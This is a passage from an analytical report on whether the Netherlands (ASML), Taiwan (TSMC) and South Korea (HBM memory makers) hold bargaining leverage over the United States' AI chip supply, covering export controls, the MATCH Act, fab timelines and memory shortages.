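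Then ASML's sales to China rose sharply. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let the company keep shipping the restricted machines until January. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of its sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. In October 2023, Washington extended its own controls to two older ASML models if they were going to factories that made advanced chips, even if the machines contained only a trace of American content.

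Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November. A former US official told Dylan that Wennink blamed the Dutch government. The size of the sales had surprised that government, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in person. In January 2024 the government revoked the licences for the two newest DUV models.

In September 2024 the Dutch government also adopted controls on the two older models. This returned licensing to the Dutch, because the American rule lapsed once they had an equivalent one. In another round of controls in December 2024, the United States used the foreign direct product rule to restrict shipments of ASML machines to China from third countries.

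### What the officials told Dylan

Dylan chose ASML as the case in which a chokepoint was most likely to give a middle power leverage. If the Dutch had little influence even with ASML, other countries should expect less. Dylan interviewed senior former officials from the Dutch and American governments and sorted their answers to several questions, including whether the Netherlands would have acted when it did without American pressure, where Dutch influence came from, and why Washington had held back from using the foreign direct product rule.

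The interviews supported the view that the Dutch would not have acted on the same schedule alone. But officials named sources of Dutch influence besides ASML: a small group of technically strong civil servants, Rutte's personal attention, and the government's close relationship with the company. The government and ASML sometimes joined calls and negotiated together.

Dylan is mostly unconvinced that the talks were a modest Dutch success. The case for that view is that Washington restricted its own companies first, the Dutch controls came months after the deal, and ASML kept selling in the meantime. The American rule of October 2023 also gave the Dutch government some protection from Chinese retaliation, because it could say that Washington had forced it to act. But the United States would not have adopted the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking, and the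 two governments had agreed in advance that the Dutch controls would come later.

Dylan's most important finding is that none of the former US officials mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for not using the foreign direct product rule sooner. They described the rule as easy to use and always available, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They gave several reasons for the delay, above all the Biden administration's wish to work with allies instead of coercing them. Several said in hindsight that they should have pushed harder or moved faster.

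This is good evidence that owning a chokepoint doesn't automatically restrain Washington. But Dylan did the research and interviews in a few weeks, so the interviews probably covered few officials. Former officials may also prefer to remember their restraint as a matter of principle.

The larger problem is that the two governments were arguing about Dutch sales to China. The Dutch wanted to keep selling there, and nothing in Dylan's account suggests that they threatened to stop selling to factories that supply America. If they made no such threat, American officials had little reason to worry about one. The talks also began before the release of ChatGPT, when few people in either government would have connected lithography machines with access to the best AI models. An American official in 2026 who knows that ASML is nearly sold out might well take a Dutch threat more seriously.

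Dylan explains the result through structural power, the political economist Susan Strange's term for the power to set the framework within which others must act. The United States dominates chip design, so it can always find some American content to attach a rule to. This explains the China dispute well, but it explains less about a dispute over supply to America, since a chip design is useless without a factory that can make the chip.

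The episode also showed that the Dutch government did not fully control ASML, since the company's sales surprised it. The government has considerable legal power over companies, but a government with such power may still be unable to bear the retaliation for using it. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks.

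### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would turn American pressure on the Dutch into law. It would ban selling advanced chipmaking tools to Chinese chipmakers and servicing the machines they already have. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is one of the sponsors, it covers every facility run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC. The sponsors also want to protect American toolmakers, who lose business when foreign competitors can sell what they cannot, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out.

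Allies would have 150 days after the bill became law to bring their controls into line. If they did not make enough progress, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a national security waiver could allow more time for talks. The US House version of the *MATCH Act* (2026) calls for new regulations within 150 days and every year after that. A company that ignored them could be fined, lose access to American technology or have its assets seized, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

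China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster.

The Dutch government responded by lobbying, and by late June its ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period, as NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported. Around the same time, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every installed machine through remote monitoring.

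Dutch criticism became sharper in November. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Four days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation (Xinhua, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026).

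Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December. Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) adds that he planned to discuss it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. Standing beside Jetten, President Macron said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, but he did not name the United States. The Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers that same week, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on 5 December.

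Congress had not yet voted. The bill's supporters had attached it to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes, and a vote was due mid-month. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) put the chance of rejection at practically nil as long as the bill stayed attached. The Dutch could still hope to have it detached or softened. They could also try to persuade Trump to use the waiver, which may be one reason for raising it in Miami.

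None of these reported Dutch statements includes a threat to withhold machines or service from the factories that supply America. Jetten argued that existing controls are enough and that Europe and the United States need each other. This may well be prudent, but after two rounds of pressure on ASML, the Dutch position as a supplier remains untested.

### Whether Dutch consent is itself leverage

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, take a more hopeful view, which Casteels summarises. They speak of sovereignty through indispensability. If Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced lithography out of China, Europe has leverage it can use without a Dutch minister threatening American factories.

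Casteels accepts the reasoning but objects that it treats the Netherlands as if it were Europe. EU law leaves export licences to national governments, so Washington can deal with The Hague alone. The Dutch also have far fewer alternatives to American markets and parts than the Americans have to Dutch consent.

The EU sets trade policy for all its members, so Europe is less divided than this suggests. Since the end of 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to respond with tariffs and other measures when a foreign government puts economic pressure on a member. Macron's remark about solidarity closely matches the purpose of that law. To use it, the EU would still need the support of other governments, which have their own American trade to protect and mostly have no company like ASML.

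Dutch consent has some value to Washington. Dutch officials can inspect ASML's records, and a company is more likely to cooperate with its own government's rules than with a foreign order it considers illegitimate. The long delay before Washington extended its own controls in 2023 suggests that it preferred to have this help. The MATCH Act would make the help less valuable, because a Dutch refusal would lead to much the same restrictions after 150 days. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the act would raise the American outside option. The Dutch could then bargain only over the quality of enforcement, which might win them a delay or an exemption but is very unlikely to win them a lasting claim on American AI.

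The bill does not improve America's alternatives in a dispute over supply to America, where ASML's position is much stronger. Casteels mentions *Europe 2031*, a widely circulated scenario by AI researchers about Europe's technological future, which treats ASML as one of the continent's few remaining sources of leverage. Relying on a single asset is dangerous because a stronger power can end the bargaining by taking it, whereas a country with a dozen can lose one and keep bargaining.

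Washington could seize some of ASML quite easily, because the sites in San Diego, San Jose and Wilton are in the United States. It could also press for a sale to American owners, although the Dutch government has had the legal power to block takeovers of sensitive technology companies since 2023. But taking the American sites would secure only the light source, not the mirrors, which Zeiss makes in Germany, or the final assembly in Veldhoven. Even an American owner of the whole company would depend on thousands of Dutch and German engineers, who could resign.

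## Taiwanese chip fabrication

Losing TSMC would hurt American AI companies much sooner than losing ASML. If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped, most deliveries of new AI processors would end within months, because a batch of advanced wafers takes only about four months to produce. But Taiwan also relies on the United States for its weapons, and possibly for its survival.

### Yield, volume and packaging

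Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 2 nanometres, although the labels no longer match any real dimension. TSMC's recent generations are N4, N3 and N2, to be followed by A16 and A14. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area or needs less power for the same work. TSMC began volume production of N2 in Taiwan in late 2025.

Samsung started making 3-nanometre chips in 2022, a few months before TSMC, but gained little from being first. Yield, the share of the chips on a wafer that work, matters more. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single defect ruins a chip. A chip of area A then works with probability e^(−AD), where D is the average number of defects per unit of area.

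Suppose a good factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a weaker one has 0.3. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, their yields are 90 and 74 percent, and the weaker factory could make up the difference with a discount. For an AI die of eight square centimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, the yields are 45 and 9 percent. The real gap is smaller because designers can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest. Still, the effect of die size helps explain how a foundry can do decent business in phone chips but win very few AI customers.

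TSMC took about 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, and Samsung took about 7 percent, according to the market researcher TrendForce. By common estimates, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and its share of AI processors is even higher. The United States had less than 10 percent of the world's wafer fabrication in 2024, down from 37 percent in 1990, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. Higher volume improves yield because engineers trace defects by studying failed chips, and a factory that runs more wafers gives them more failures to study.

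TSMC's third strength is advanced packaging. Its main method for AI chips, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), starts with an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board has. Machines bond the logic dies and memory stacks side by side onto the interposer through thousands of tiny bumps, fill the gaps with resin, and mount the assembly on a base. A mistake at this stage wastes parts that already worked. If a package holds two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and each attachment succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of packages survive (0.99¹⁰), compared with only 74 percent if each attachment succeeds 97 percent of the time.

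TSMC is still adding packaging capacity in Taiwan, where former sugarcane fields in Chiayi county are becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*).

### How long a replacement would take

TSMC's record in Arizona gives a lower limit on how long a new plant takes to reach volume production. The company announced its first plant there in May 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024, four and a half years later, even though it already had the manufacturing process, the suppliers and a working factory to copy, and sent experienced engineers from Taiwan. TSMC completed the building for its second plant in 2025 but expects volume production only in the second half of 2027, because it must first install the equipment, get the line to produce good chips consistently and let customers test their designs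 on it.

A rival would need longer to replace TSMC's volume at comparable yields without its help. Five to eight years seems a fair guess, less than the ten suggested for EUV machines, mainly because Intel and Samsung already make advanced chips and can buy the same tools. Intel opened its factories to outside customers in 2021, and in late 2025 it began volume production on 18A, a process it presents as a competitor to N2. At that point its own laptop processors took most of the output. Microsoft and Amazon had each chosen 18A for a chip, but no large AI processor depended on it.

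Even so, Taiwan's input is probably the hardest to do without. If ASML stops delivering, a factory still has its lithography machines, but a data centre that wants to grow needs new processors every month. Few companies hold large stocks of processors, because they are scarce and lose value quickly.

### The American plants in late 2026

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. At the ceremony, President Trump put the total investment at $365 billion, which the company corrected to $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Most of the TSMC dates below come from GeekRadar, and the dates for equipment and site work come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The wafer numbers are company plans or press estimates, not measured output.

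| Plant | Process | Position | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | N4 | Volume production since late 2024 | 20,000 in the 2020 plan |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | N3 | Equipment due from late 2026, volume production in second half of 2027 | About 30,000, implied by the 2022 plan |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | N2 and A16 | Equipment due September 2027, volume production by end of decade | Not published |
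| TSMC Arizona, fabs 4 and 5 | Not settled in public; A14 eventually on the site | Site preparation and groundbreaking | Not published |
| Intel, Chandler, Arizona | 18A | Volume production since late 2025 | About 40,000 when full |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometre class | First production planned for 2026 | 20,000 to 50,000 planned |

The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports that yields at the first fab are comparable to those in Taiwan. This answers an old doubt about whether American factories could make such chips well, at least while TSMC runs them. Samsung's plant has one large known customer, Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025 for chips used mainly in cars and robots.

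None of TSMC's Arizona plants can yet package an AI processor. When Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Arizona-made wafer of Blackwell processors in October 2025, the dies still had to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. TSMC began early work on its own packaging plant in Arizona in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029, according to *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another near Phoenix and aims to start production in 2028. Intel can already do advanced packaging in New Mexico, but a processor designed around TSMC's method would need to be redesigned and tested before Intel could package it there.

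### How much America could make without Taiwan

Without Taiwan, the United States could currently meet probably less than 5 percent of its demand for finished AI processors. Wafers aren't the main obstacle. One wafer holds about 60 of the largest dies. If two-thirds were usable and each processor used two, as Blackwell does, 20,000 wafers a month would make about 400,000 processors, or almost 5 million a year. That is probably comparable to Nvidia's worldwide sales in 2025.

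But other customers already use those wafers. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the Arizona fab in 2026. If the average chip measures one square centimetre, about 600 fit on a wafer, and Apple would need about 14,000 wafers a month. Many of its chips are smaller, so the number may be lower. The US government could order the plant to make AI chips first, but they would be an older generation, because Nvidia's newer Rubin processors use N3. The Arizona chips would also need packaging that hardly exists outside Taiwan.

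Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, forecast in January 2026 that the United States would have about 15 percent of Taiwanese companies' combined Taiwan–US capacity at 5 nanometres and below by 2030, and 20 percent by 2036. If AI chips take the same share of wafers in Arizona as in Taiwan, Arizona would supply about 15 percent of the AI chips these companies make in the two places in 2030. If we assume that American AI needs 40 percent of the combined capacity and that Washington reserves all of Arizona's output for it, the plants could meet just over a third of American needs (15 ÷ 40). If American AI needs more than 40 percent, they would meet a smaller share.

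Intel and Samsung might raise the emergency total to about half if designers had prepared versions of their chips for those factories. Slow packaging plants could keep the total well below half. Kung's forecast predates TSMC's July 2026 expansion, which could increase the Arizona share, though perhaps not by much before 2030. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond, but only once the company finishes all the fabs it has announced.

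### From half the chips to a quota

In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told NewsNation that America should make half of the chips it uses and Taiwan the other half. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led the trade talks, replied on 1 October that her team had never agreed to a fifty-fifty split and would not.

The United States and Taiwan signed an investment memorandum on 15 January 2026. The Commerce Department's fact sheet describes how the United States would treat Taiwanese chips under future Section 232 duties, tariffs a president can impose on national security grounds. A Taiwanese company building new American capacity may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity duty-free during the approved construction period, and 1.5 times its new capacity duty-free after the plant is complete.

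Suppose a company plans a plant for 30,000 wafers a month. During construction, it can import the equivalent of 75,000 wafers duty-free. When the plant opens, the allowance falls to 45,000, but the plant's 30,000 American wafers replace the same number of Taiwanese ones, so the company can still supply 75,000 without paying the duty.

In the end, 40 percent of the wafers, 30,000 of 75,000, come from America. Taipei refused a half but accepted terms that require a company to make that 40 percent of its American supply in America if it wants to pay no duty. Lutnick told CNBC the same day that the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng called that impossible in February, and the memorandum doesn't oblige any company to reach it. Companies can import more than the quota at a reduced duty, so the cost of falling short depends on that rate, which Washington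 has yet to set.

These terms are legally weak. In January, Cheng said the two governments had not finalised the rates and quotas, according to the news service Focus Taiwan. In February they signed a fuller Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, but International Trade Insights found no reference to Section 232 tariffs in it. The promise appears instead in the memorandum, which USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says confirms preferential treatment for Taiwan. In June, Cheng was still asking Washington to settle the quota and exemption list before imposing any broad chip tariff, and hoped the tariff would come as late as possible (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)).

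The February agreement also capped the general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent, except where the normal duty was already higher. That tariff then lost its legal basis, and Washington began rebuilding it through investigations of unfair trade under Section 301 of its trade law. On 25 November, American officials again proposed 15 percent for Taiwan, with a final decision expected in January or February 2027 (謝, 2026, *台灣建議稅率為15%不疊加*). Taiwan's farmers and traditional manufacturers pay 10 percent in the meantime. Cheng plans to send the agreement and the memorandum to the legislature only after Washington confirms the rate (謝, 2026, *美車何時進口零關稅？*). Neither had gone to a vote ten months after the signing.

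The current US chip duty is 25 percent on a narrow band of advanced processors, and it exempts those for American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, estimates that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost entirely free of this duty in the first half of 2026. At the full rate, the duty on them would have been close to $36 billion. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, writes that the exemption depends on a Commerce Department review that was due on 1 July and had not appeared by late August. Stan also reports an industry association's estimate that ending the exemption would cost America $90 billion a year. The association represents companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimate may be high.

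Even so, the exemption is good evidence that dependence restrains Washington. It spared AI hardware because a tariff would have hurt American companies. It applies to any country's chips, so Taiwan did not have to bargain for it, and it gives Taiwan no claim on the models that run on those chips.

### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwan has its own rule about where TSMC may build. In April 2025 its legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act to require companies to get approval before certain overseas investments, which officials can refuse on grounds of national security or economic harm. The amended article doesn't mention process generations, and officials set that standard separately. They first spoke of keeping foreign plants one generation behind Taiwan (N-1), and in late 2025 of keeping them two generations behind (N-2).

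How strict the N-2 rule is depends on what counts as a generation. When the second Arizona fab starts making N3 chips in 2027, Taiwan should be making both N2 and A16. N3 will be two generations behind only if A16 counts as a generation of its own. A16's design largely suggests that it is an improved N2, which would put N3 one generation behind and break the rule. The third fab raises the same question, because TSMC aims to start A14 production in 2028, probably in Taiwan, before N2 and A16 reach volume production in Arizona.

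These gaps are close to what TSMC would choose anyway, because its researchers work in Taiwan and it is easier to fix a new process in a factory near the people who designed it. The rule would seriously constrain TSMC only if American customers or officials wanted A14 in Arizona at the same time as in Taiwan. AMD has said it plans to use A14 in Arizona but has not given a date.

### The silicon shield

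The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chips protect it from a Chinese attack. China would hesitate to destroy factories that its own industry needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend them. Growth in AI seems to strengthen the American motive, because Washington now wants the chips for a technology it considers decisive.

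Taiwan's chip industry now does less to deter China from attacking. American export controls already keep TSMC's best AI processors from most Chinese buyers, so China would lose less from a war than it would have ten years ago, and the United States would lose more. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, thought in 2023 that China would neither invade because of chips nor refrain because of them. He had also warned that nobody could take TSMC by force, since its factories need constant contact with foreign suppliers. This would make TSMC less valuable to an invader but would not necessarily stop one whose aim was political.

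Lutnick treated American dependence on Taiwan's chips as an obstacle to defending the island. In the NewsNation interview, he asked how the United States could protect Taiwan if nearly all its chips had to come from there by ship or plane. His argument has some merit, because a country that could lose its AI hardware in a blockade might seek a compromise with Beijing. But an America with its own factories wouldn't necessarily fight harder, because it would also have less to lose if Taiwan fell.

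Taiwan mattered to American strategy long before it made advanced chips, because it lies between Japan and the Philippines and because other allies would take its loss as a warning. The chips are probably one reason among several for defending Taiwan, so losing them would weaken the case but not end it.

### Why Taiwan can hardly withhold

Taiwan's government has some control over TSMC. It owns about 6 percent of the company through a government fund, and it licenses exports of strategic goods. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, then suspended them two days later to allow talks. Limiting exports to the United States would probably be riskier, because the United States buys far more chips than South Africa and supplies Taiwan with missiles.

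Trump approved a record $11 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025, but a second package of about $14 billion has stalled. After meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, Trump called the second package a good "bargaining chip", according to Reuters' *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026). American law requires the United States to provide Taiwan with the means to defend itself, and both parties in Congress largely support the sales, but the president can evidently delay them. Because the package became a bargaining point in US talks with China, Taiwan can lose from a deal it has no part in negotiating.

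In the bargaining formula used earlier, Taiwan's outside option is terrible. If the total value is 100 and the American outside option is 20, a Taiwanese outside option of −200 would give Taiwan −60, so it would accept a large loss to keep the relationship. But abandoning Taiwan would also do the United States great harm, because a Chinese takeover could deprive American companies of nearly all their new processors.

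Smaller threats are easier to believe, and Washington has more of them than Taiwan does. It can delay a weapons shipment, raise a tariff or slow an export licence without risking a war. Taiwan's milder options mostly hurt TSMC, which earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. The trade agreement may add to the imbalance, because Taiwan plans to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil between 2025 and 2029, and its factories need imported fuel.

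Taiwan also has a weak diplomatic position for bargaining with others. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that Taiwan was only a guest when the American-led Pax Silica group on AI supply chains began. Forethought's proposed AI treaty does not include Taiwan among its founding members.

### Whether each American plant spends the leverage

TSMC's investment in Arizona has followed the pattern of the obsolescing bargain. The company first promised $12 billion, and by 2024 Washington was offering $6.6 billion in grants. Once the first factory was running, Washington relied more on the threat of tariffs. TSMC pledged another $100 billion in March 2025 and $100 billion more in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January deal for the latest increase.

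American pressure only partly explains why TSMC is building in Arizona. *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said American customers had urged the company to speed up the second fab. Customers who fear a blockade will pay for a second source whatever the tariff. Refusing to build would also have been risky for TSMC, because Washington, which took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025, could have pushed orders towards Intel.

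Moving production to Phoenix therefore affects TSMC and Taiwan differently. The company keeps its customers and profits, but the government in Taipei loses some of its hold over American supply because the plant and its machines are under American law. In Williamson's terms, Taiwan has given a hostage that is very useful to the holder, which is the wrong kind to give. President Lai Ching-te is more optimistic. In *President Lai holds press conference following high-level national security meeting* (Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2026), he argued that clusters of Taiwanese companies in America would preserve Taiwan's long-term advantage by tying its chip industry to American AI.

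Lai has a point as long as the Arizona plants depend on Taiwan for new processes, experienced engineers and packaging. An American government that seized them could probably keep the existing production lines running for a while, but it would have trouble moving to the next generation. The packaging plants will remove the most immediate of these dependencies around 2028 or 2029, and some processors could then go from blank wafer to finished product without passing through Taiwan.

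Taiwan's best remaining leverage is probably its power to approve what TSMC builds abroad. Withholding chips would endanger the island, but delaying permission for TSMC's A14 process in Arizona would not interrupt current chip deliveries. Taipei could tie that permission to a fixed schedule of arms deliveries, or to guaranteed access to American models, and release the technology in stages as Washington complied. In the January deal, Taiwan got relief from a broad chip tariff that Washington still had not imposed in late 2026, and the fact sheets do not mention access to models.

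## South Korean memory

TSMC cannot finish an AI processor without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and SK Hynix and Samsung earned about 82 percent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The only other large supplier, Micron, is American, so Korean memory should be easier for Washington to replace than Dutch machines or Taiwanese factories, but Micron has already sold most of what it will make in 2027.

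### Why a processor waits for its memory

A language model generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the processor must read the model's active weights, the numbers the model learned in training, from memory. Suppose these weights fill 200 gigabytes, at one byte each, and the processor can do 10¹⁶ operations a second. The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per weight, then takes 0.04 milliseconds.

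Reading the weights from memory takes far longer than computing with them. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation, holds 36 gigabytes and delivers more than 2.8 terabytes a second, according to Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*. Reading the weights from eight stacks takes about 9 milliseconds, so the processor would sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Reading them from ordinary server memory would take roughly a third of a second.

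Operators reduce the waste by serving hundreds of users together, since one reading of the weights then produces a token for each of them. But the processor must also store and reread intermediate results for every conversation, which take up more HBM as the conversation gets longer. Memory often limits how many users one processor can serve.

### Stacking, bonding and qualification

An HBM stack starts as DRAM, the working memory in every computer and phone. The manufacturer makes thousands of vertical holes in each memory die, fills them with copper and grinds the die thinner than a sheet of paper. It then stacks about twelve of these dies on a base die that manages data transfer to and from the processor, and tiny solder bumps connect the copper columns in adjacent layers.

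The companies bond the layers differently. SK Hynix stacks the dies, melts the bumps together in an oven and fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron have mostly put a film between the dies and pressed each one down under heat. Thin dies warp easily under either method, and small failure rates compound with each layer, as they do in advanced packaging. If each of twelve layers goes on correctly 98 percent of the time, only about 78 percent of stacks work.

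A stack that works in the memory maker's laboratory still has to pass the customer's qualification tests. Nvidia, for example, tests samples for speed, heat and errors, then tests them again in a package with its processor and in running servers. If a fault comes from the die's design, the supplier must revise it and process new wafers, which takes months. Samsung announced its twelve-layer HBM3E, the previous generation, in February 2024 but reportedly didn't pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025.

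The market leader, SK Hynix, can also run into technical problems. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) recounts a June 2026 TrendForce report that the company was having trouble with data signals in HBM4. The problem delayed qualification and pushed volume production into the third quarter. SK Hynix moved some of the idle capacity to ordinary DRAM.

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows how quickly the HBM market can shift. The figures are shares of revenue, and the last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.

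| Supplier | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may since have taken the lead. The brokerage Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two were almost level in the second quarter, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's shares of 50 and 33 percent, so Samsung's lead is uncertain.

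It also matters little to Washington. UBS expects Samsung to ship 41 percent of HBM in 2027 and SK Hynix 39 percent, which would leave the Korean total at 80 percent. The three companies' second-quarter shares score about 3,900 on the concentration index that Akimitsu uses. The score would be above 7,000 if Seoul could direct both Korean companies as one seller.

### The shortage of 2026

Nearly every kind of memory became scarce in 2026. Third-quarter DRAM revenue rose 369 percent from a year earlier to almost $200 billion, while shipments grew only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, and TrendForce expected another 20 percent in the fourth (东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026)). Together those increases would triple the price in nine months.

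HBM helped cause the shortage. By the industry's usual estimate, it uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabit as ordinary DRAM, so each wafer a company moves to HBM reduces the total supply of memory. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that this ratio is rising. AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM than before, up to 1.5 terabytes for each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's newest racks.

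The average price of HBM was lower in mid-2026 than a year earlier because the older HBM3E lost value and HBM4 arrived late (ICT Business, *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*). The price should rise in 2027, when TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 a gigabit (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). At that price, the memory for a processor with eight 36-gigabyte stacks would cost roughly $7,000 to $13,000.

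TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage, will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high, since these companies must also pay for processors, buildings and power. But even at 47 percent, memory makers would collect a much larger share than foreign suppliers of the hardest-to-make parts did in 2025, when those suppliers received a fairly small portion of American AI spending.

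Most of the large new DRAM factories will not open until 2028. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to rise, so Han's sources may be describing the supply left for smaller buyers. NAND prices already fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects a NAND surplus in 2027.

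### How much Micron could replace

Micron has roughly 18 percent of the HBM market, so it could meet about that share of current purchases if Korean supply stopped tomorrow, and it could not quickly make more. By September, customers had committed to more than 75 percent of its total 2027 output, and it had contracts for most of its 2027 HBM, according to 华尔街见闻's *美光电话会* (2026), a report on its earnings call.

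Current purchases also understate demand. Rallies' *Micron Accelerates 1-Gamma DRAM Ramp and HBM4 Shipments* reports that buyers were getting only half to two-thirds of the memory they ordered. If that holds for HBM generally, Micron's 18 percent share of sales would meet 9 to 12 percent of demand. Washington could, however, reserve all of Micron's HBM for American companies. If those companies buy 72 percent of the world's HBM, in line with the American share of new AI computing capacity, Micron could cover a quarter of their current purchases.

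How fast Micron could grow is harder to estimate. In December 2025 the company forecast that the HBM market would grow about 40 percent a year through 2028. The table uses that rate for demand, sets today's purchases at 100, and shows three growth paths for Micron, the last two of which are hypothetical.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World demand | 100 | 140 | 196 |
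| Micron grows with the market | 18 (18%) | 25 (18%) | 35 (18%) |
| Micron doubles every year | 18 (18%) | 36 (26%) | 72 (37%) |
| Micron triples, then grows by half | 18 (18%) | 54 (39%) | 81 (41%) |

Micron could conceivably double its HBM output every year, though that would be ambitious. It has been increasing HBM4 output about twice as fast as it did the comparable HBM3E product, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if its output doubled every year, Micron would meet only about half of American demand after two years.

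To triple its HBM output in a year, Micron would have to convert ordinary DRAM lines and find enough stacking equipment. If HBM now takes a fifth of its DRAM wafers (a guess), converting every line would raise Micron's HBM output from 18% to 90% of today's total HBM supply. Micron would then make no ordinary memory for American servers, which would also have lost the Korean companies' two-thirds of the DRAM market.

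Fully replacing South Korean memory would probably take three to five years. That is less than the estimates for Taiwanese fabrication and Dutch lithography because Micron already has a qualified product and mainly needs more factories. Most of its factories are abroad, however. In September 2025 Micron was making its newest DRAM in Taiwan and preparing to make it in Japan. It expects the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in 2027. Micron is a reasonable backup in a dispute with South Korea, but a war over Taiwan could also cut off some of its supply.

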